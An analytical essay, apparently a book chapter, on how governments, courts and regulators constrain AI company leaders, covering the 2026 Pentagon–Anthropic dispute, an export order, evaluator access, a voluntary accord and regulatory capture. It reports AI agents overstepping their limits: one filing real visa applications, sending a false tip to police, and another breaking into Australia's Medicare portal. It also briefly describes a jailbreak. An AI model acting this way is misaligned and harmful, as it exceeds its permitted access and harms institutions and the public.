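On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defence. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience"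 agree.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. But he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

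The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The ban on dealing with contractors was much more dangerous. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no legal basis for the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. Lin saw no evidence for the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version of Claude. She noted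 that the government had treated the company as essential to national security when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act. But she wrote that the Pentagon could choose whatever AI supplier it liked.

In the Washington, D.C., case, by contrast, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. The government's need for AI thus strengthened its position against an AI company.

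On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

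On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider boycott.

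Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the best case for the government. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to one embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reasonable objection to a supplier that interferes partway through an operation, but a weaker one to limits that the Pentagon accepted for two years, set by a company that offered to help it move to another supplier. It also doesn't justify punishing Anthropic's other customers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the September ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what could get them excluded.

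Amodei's values clearly affected Anthropic's decision. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the February deadline. A different leader of Anthropic could well have signed. The effect on the military is less clear. The Pentagon had to replace a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", but it could still ask another company for the two uses Anthropic had prohibited.

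The government also still needed Anthropic during the dispute. In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model it was withholding from general sale, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using it. Neither side had complete power over the other. Officials could punish Anthropic for refusing one service, but they still wanted another. Anthropic could keep its limits because it had plenty of other customers.

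### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

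Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and this order covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company without such checks may have to shut off access for all users to comply with an order that covers only foreigners.

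According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It thought applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

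The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The reversal does not prove the order was a mistake, since the review could have led to better safeguards.

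For 18 days, Amodei's opinion of the model's safety had no effect on whether customers could use it. Another chief executive would almost certainly have obeyed too, because defying export controls can lead to prison. So the order passes the authority test much more clearly than most AI rules do. But it worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

### What outside evaluators get to see

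Officials need to know what a model can do before they can decide whether to stop it. Government agencies and independent organisations test frontier models, but they often depend on the developer for access. The developer can decide how long testers get and whether they may examine a version without safeguards, which is often the best way to measure what a model could do for an attacker. It can also decide whether they see the model's written reasoning or any models that only employees use.

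Suppose a team of outside testers has a 3% chance of finding a dangerous flaw on any given day. They have about a 26% chance of finding it with 10 days of access and about an 84% chance with 60. If a leader gives them 10 days and they miss the flaw, the leader can truthfully announce that outside experts tested the model and found no serious problem.

Dependence on the companies is a realistic concern. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model over a relatively short period and with only simple tools. A better test might have shown that the model was more capable. Evaluators who criticise a company may also worry that it will give them less access next time, although companies have some reason to keep working with credible evaluators, whose approval reassures customers.

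A government with good access to a model can still miss flaws in it. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. But the US government intervened three days after the launch because of a narrower jailbreak.

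Officials also depend on companies to tell them about accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House then called notifying the government and repairing any harm "not optional". The White House was asserting its authority, but officials can most easily enforce these requirements against companies that admit what happened.

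Legislation can reduce this dependence. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. A leader who dislikes scrutiny then has less freedom to refuse it. But the Commission still needs people who can design good tests, and the companies are competing to hire them.

### An economy exposed to AI

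Governments have reason to fear a collapse in AI investment even if they never use the technology. Angelo reported that Anthropic's release of Claude Cowork in February 2026, with tools for work such as sales and finance, set off a trillion-dollar fall in software shares. Investors feared that the product would make other companies' software obsolete. Those losses came from an AI product's success, and a failure could hurt different companies.

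The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares would also suffer in a downturn. Circular financing is one reason for concern. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on that chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, and the AI company looks stronger because it has the computing power to grow. If the AI company's customers then spend less than expected, the chipmaker's investment loses value and the orders for its chips may stop at the same time.

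A rule that slowed AI development could have a similar effect. If companies planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres next year and the rule cut that by $100 billion, the reduction would equal about a third of 1% of American GDP, not counting the effects of any fall in share prices. A president facing an election might prefer to delay the rule. This is Lindblom's mechanism, and it would work even if no AI company had asked for a delay.

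But economic dependence has also led governments to take over companies and remove their leaders. In the financial crisis of 2008, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, took a stake of almost 80% and replaced its chief executive. The following year it forced out Rick Wagoner, the head of General Motors, and took about 60% of the reorganised company. Both firms had run out of money, so officials could set conditions. An AI company that needed a rescue might lose its independence in the same way, and founders with special voting shares would probably have to give up some control to get the money.

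### A government stake in OpenAI

Altman has proposed a friendlier form of government ownership. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund could pay returns directly to Americans, much as Alaska shares its oil wealth with residents. The plan was preliminary in October 2026 and would probably need Congress's approval.

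A 5% stake would not let the government overrule Altman, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the directors. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

The stake could still affect how officials regulate OpenAI. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the public's shares would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that reduced its value by 10% would cost the fund $5 billion. Voters who received a yearly payment might notice the loss more than the added safety.

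A 5% stake in OpenAI would give officials a reason to favour it over its American competitors. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through the 21% federal tax on corporate profits. This makes the stake look less important, but the tax applies to OpenAI's competitors as well. A fund that owned equal shares of all the frontier companies would avoid the favouritism, though it would still profit from fast growth in the industry.

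Altman's motives are hard to judge. He may sincerely want the public to share the gains, but the proposal could also make OpenAI harder to regulate. It would affect officials in much the same way whatever his motives.

### Protection or control

The oil case suggests that a government's dependence on companies protects them from rules, while the steel seizure and the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggest that it leads the government to take control of them. Officials can do both to the same company. The table compares what a company's leader could still decide if one tendency became much stronger than the other.

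| Choice | If dependence protects the company | If dependence leads to control |
|---|---|---|
| What the model refuses | The leader decides for most users | Officials decide on security matters, and the leader decides most of the rest |
| When to release a model | The leader, unless the danger is obvious | Officials can delay or stop it |
| Whether to serve the military | The leader can set terms if the model is hard to replace | Officials can demand service, subject to the courts |
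| How fast to develop AI | The leader, under pressure from competitors | Officials can slow it down or speed it up |

If governments mainly protect the companies they depend on, leaders' values matter a great deal for decisions about releasing models and the pace of development, because officials would tolerate risks that they would punish in a less useful industry. If governments mainly control the companies, a leader might still decide how a chatbot discusses politics or treats a lonely user, since defence officials have little reason to care. The leader could also resign or decline to build the next model, but the government might keep the existing one.

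A government would find it difficult to keep control of an AI company without the company's cooperation. It could seize the data centres and a model's weights, but it would need researchers to train the next model, and they could leave. A leader whom the staff admire would therefore keep some power even after a takeover, though less if AI systems could do the researchers' work.

The evidence so far also suggests that officials punish restraint more readily than recklessness. Amodei faced severe retaliation for withholding a service from the military, while a leader eager to provide it would have had little trouble with the Pentagon. The June order shows that officials will sometimes restrain a company, but they were responding to an immediate hacking risk rather than the general speed of development.

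A leader who slows down may eventually face the same pressure as one who refuses a contract. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January has deprived the government of little, because competitors are still building theirs. If Anthropic were the only company able to make a model the military badly needed, officials might see a two-month delay much as Truman saw the threatened steel strike.

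## Who writes the rules, and whose values replace the leader's

Officials with the power to constrain an AI company may still not be independent of it. Economists have doubted for half a century that regulators are usually independent of the industries they regulate.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, made the standard case for this doubt in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and help fixing prices. Politicians want votes and money, which companies can offer in return.

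Customers outnumber companies but usually lose fights over rules, because each customer has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 each a year and gives four companies $50 million each a year. Each company will hire lobbyists to protect its $50 million, but hardly any customers will spend an afternoon studying a rule that costs them $2.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States tended to have tighter limits where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed with trains most directly, and looser limits where many farms had trucks. Limits meant only to protect roads should not have depended on the railroads' interests. But states with better roads also had looser limits, so protecting roads did have some influence.

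The theory fits Insull's campaign for state commissions and Kolko's account of the 1887 railroad law, but not the Interstate Commerce Commission's record after 1910.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), replied that scholars often assert regulatory capture without proving it. They reserve the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that benefits an industry does not prove capture, since good rules can do that too. Meat inspection, for example, makes people more willing to buy meat. Leniency does not prove it either, since a regulator may have a small budget or honest doubts.

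In a chapter on measurement, Carpenter sets out what an accuser has to show:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for someone to dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry meant to cause the change and did something capable of causing it.

Ohio's House Bill 6 comes close to meeting this standard because prosecutors could trace FirstEnergy's money to the politician who pushed the law through, and few cases leave a record like that.

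Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a rule is worse than it should be but still better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the rule. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than repeal it. Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out, but an industry can also weaken or block rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. The book argues that governments can prevent much of this. One chapter examines public offices that argue before state insurance regulators on behalf of consumers like the $2 customers.

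### The accord of 29 September

The main federal arrangement for frontier AI is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the text. It asks each company for four layers of control:

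1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all these reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

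The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord does not say how much risk is too much, so a company could pass with controls designed to do very little.

Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public body receives the audits or can punish a company for a bad one. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to the text, though, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

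The fourth layer will restrain some leaders much more than others. Zuckerberg could replace the members of a committee that displeased him. On such a committee at Anthropic, directors chosen by the company's trust could oppose Amodei with less fear of losing their seats.

The companies may soon write more detailed rules as well. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders establish such a body. This matters because companies could leave out their own incidents. By Görgen's account, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and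 told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol.

So the accord fails the independence condition, because the companies apply the rules to themselves. Whether they captured the government is a separate question. A plausible minimum for the public interest is that someone outside a company learns of a dangerous failure and can act on it. The accord falls short of that, but it did not replace a stricter federal rule, so a charge of capture would have to be that the industry blocked one. But Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published plans that went further than the accord, and Trump had his own reasons for preferring a voluntary system. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him promising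 that day to "never stifle the growth" of the technology and describing a race with China that has no second place. A government that believes this may leave companies alone even if they don't lobby it.

### "Not optional"

Ten days later the administration sounded much stricter. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications.

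The White House's statement that reporting incidents is "not optional" came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just created. The full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), mentions the companies' agreement with the government but no statute, and it does not specify a penalty.

The task force's next steps were milder than its language. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

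Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is designing the system companies will use to report. His department is still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation. A company deciding how much to admit in a report will probably consider who will read it.

The accord has gained some indirect legal weight since then. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI, and cited the accord's call for rigorous controls. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that prosecutors will consider whether a company's leaders understood the risks and had suitable controls, and may give credit for reporting problems. An executive who ignored the accord could therefore look worse if the company broke the law. But the guidance "creates no new legal obligations", and a model's unplanned behaviour is not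 in itself a crime.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their founders also spent money trying to influence who would write the laws. Much of it went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which opposes separate AI rules in each state, was the largest group favoring lighter regulation. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, and its main backers were Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta committed another $65 million to groups active in state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

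By February, Leading the Future and Meta together had about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because Public First Action had other donors and the campaign ran until November. Still, spending like this is good evidence for the third part of Carpenter's standard, intent and action. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. An attack like that can discourage other legislators even if the target wins.

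The RAISE Act is probably the best American case for corrosive capture in AI. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million, which moved policy towards what the industry had sought. The first part of the standard is harder to meet. Hochul argued for matching California's law, and a legislator with no ties to the industry could also prefer one set of rules to two conflicting ones. The evidence makes capture plausible but doesn't establish it.

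### Sacks's charge against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, thinks the danger comes from the companies that ask for regulation. He called Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block dangerous models, "regulatory capture".

Regulation can protect large companies by acting as a barrier to entry, as Stigler argued. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Amodei's proposed chip controls would also hold back Chinese competitors.

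But to prove capture, Sacks would have to show that the plan departs from what the public needs, as well as that it benefits Anthropic. A legislator with no stake in the industry might well want someone to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. The plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's training runs and releases. Its main duties concern frontier models, which a company with sales of $100 million could hardly afford to train. Congress could also exempt smaller firms explicitly, as New York did.

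Sacks's own position is also more open than Amodei's to the charge that the industry will run its regulator. He welcomed the September accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, each company's audits go to its own board. Anyone who fears that the industry will control a regulator should be at least as worried about the industry regulating itself.

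Sacks could still be right about what happens later. A new agency would need experts, and most of them work for the companies or hope to, so they might favour the companies. This danger is greater under Hassabis's plan for a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Public funding and an office that argues for the public would reduce the danger.

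### Leaders who choose their own constraints

The dispute over Amodei's plan shows a circularity in the claim that institutions will neutralise AI leaders, because the leaders are helping to decide which institutions exist. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis proposes a body that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These bodies would leave company leaders with very different amounts of discretion.

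Leaders also have unusual access to the people who will choose among such plans. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the accord and the next day brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, argues that public fear of AI means chief executives can no longer oppose all regulation. She says the next best move is to "place yourself in the driver's seat".

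Suppose Congress passes a strict law on releases in 2028 that binds every company equally. Someone who applied the replacement test in 2029 would find that Anthropic behaves the same under Amodei as it would under a leader who dislikes regulation. But the other leader might have given the $20 million to Leading the Future in 2026 and lobbied against the bill. If that would have been enough to defeat it, Amodei's values mattered a great deal, and the test missed their effect because it started too late. Greenstein's warning about leaders who shape their own circumstances applies to the law too.

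The circularity has limits. Amodei and Zuckerberg have funded opposing sides, so their efforts partly cancel out. Voters and accidents also affect what Congress does, and no leader has yet persuaded it to adopt a plan. Regulation can also go further than the people who asked for it wanted, as it did with the railroads after 1906. But the hope of good rules later doesn't make leaders' values irrelevant now, because those values help determine whether the rules come and how strict they are. A law that Amodei helped to pass could even extend his influence by binding successors who disagreed with him.

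### Do institutions only move the question?

One objection is that an institution can neutralise an AI leader's values only by substituting somebody else's. An official with the power to overrule any AI leader would have values too. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of his view of what a supplier owes the military, and one different judge on the appeals court could have changed the result. Anthropic's trustees would bring their own priorities to choosing directors. On this view, people who worry about Altman or Musk should worry just as much about ministers and presidents.

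The objection is correct that values do not disappear. But a constitution can impose constraints that few founders accept. It can divide an office among several people, limit their terms and let others appeal against their decisions, so that any one person's values matter less.

Imagine a company has trained a model that is excellent at designing drugs but might also help a small group make a dangerous virus. Experts disagree about how likely that is. The company wants to publish the model's weights, which nobody could take back later. Suppose 20% of the people who might plausibly be the one to decide would approve the release, because they value open access highly, and the other 80% would refuse.

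A founder with a majority of the votes can decide in an afternoon without giving reasons. There is a 20% chance that the weights become public, and that depends entirely on who the founder is.

**A single minister** has no shares in the company and has to defend the decision in public. That may improve the decision, but a minister has other motives, and might approve the release to please voters before an election or refuse it because the company had criticised the government. If ministers' views are distributed like founders', the chance is still 20%, and replacing the minister matters as much as replacing the founder did. The government can dismiss a minister who chose badly, but it can't take back weights that have already been released.

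**A commission** of five, deciding by majority, gives a different result. If the members' views are independent of one another, the chance that at least three would approve is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. One member's vote decides the matter only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 15% of the time. Replacing a commissioner with someone of opposite values would therefore change the outcome in about 15% of cases, whereas replacing the founder or the minister in this way would always change it.

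Appeals correct wrongful refusals better than wrongful approvals. A company that the commission wrongly refuses can appeal and publish the weights later, having lost only time, but an appeal against a wrongful approval is useless once the weights are out. To prevent this, the law would have to make the company wait until the time for appeals had passed, and ensure that someone with no stake in the release, such as a public advocate, could bring one.

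If the hearing took 60 days and the appeal 90, patients would wait about five months for better drug research. At the current rate measured by METR, the best models' time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in that time, and a competitor in another country might have published something similar. A minister or founder can act much faster when a danger is sudden. A sensible compromise would let one official stop a release for a few weeks, after which the ban would lapse unless the commission confirmed it. The directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June lasted 18 days, so a ban of a few weeks would have been long enough.

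The 6% figure also depends on the members thinking independently. If one president chose all five from the same circle, they might vote as a bloc, and the chance of release would go back to 20%. A limit on members from one party, like the one at the Interstate Commerce Commission, gives some protection, but not much if a president can remove members at will, because the commission is then not very different from a single minister. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, and its Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

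A commission also reflects the prevailing opinion among the people eligible to join it. If 60% of them would approve the release instead of 20%, the commission would approve it 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single minister drawn from the same group. Dividing the office makes the decision depend less on one person and more on whoever makes the appointments. Fixed, staggered terms can slow that influence. If one commissioner's term ended each year and the president could not dismiss the others, a president might need three years to appoint a new majority.
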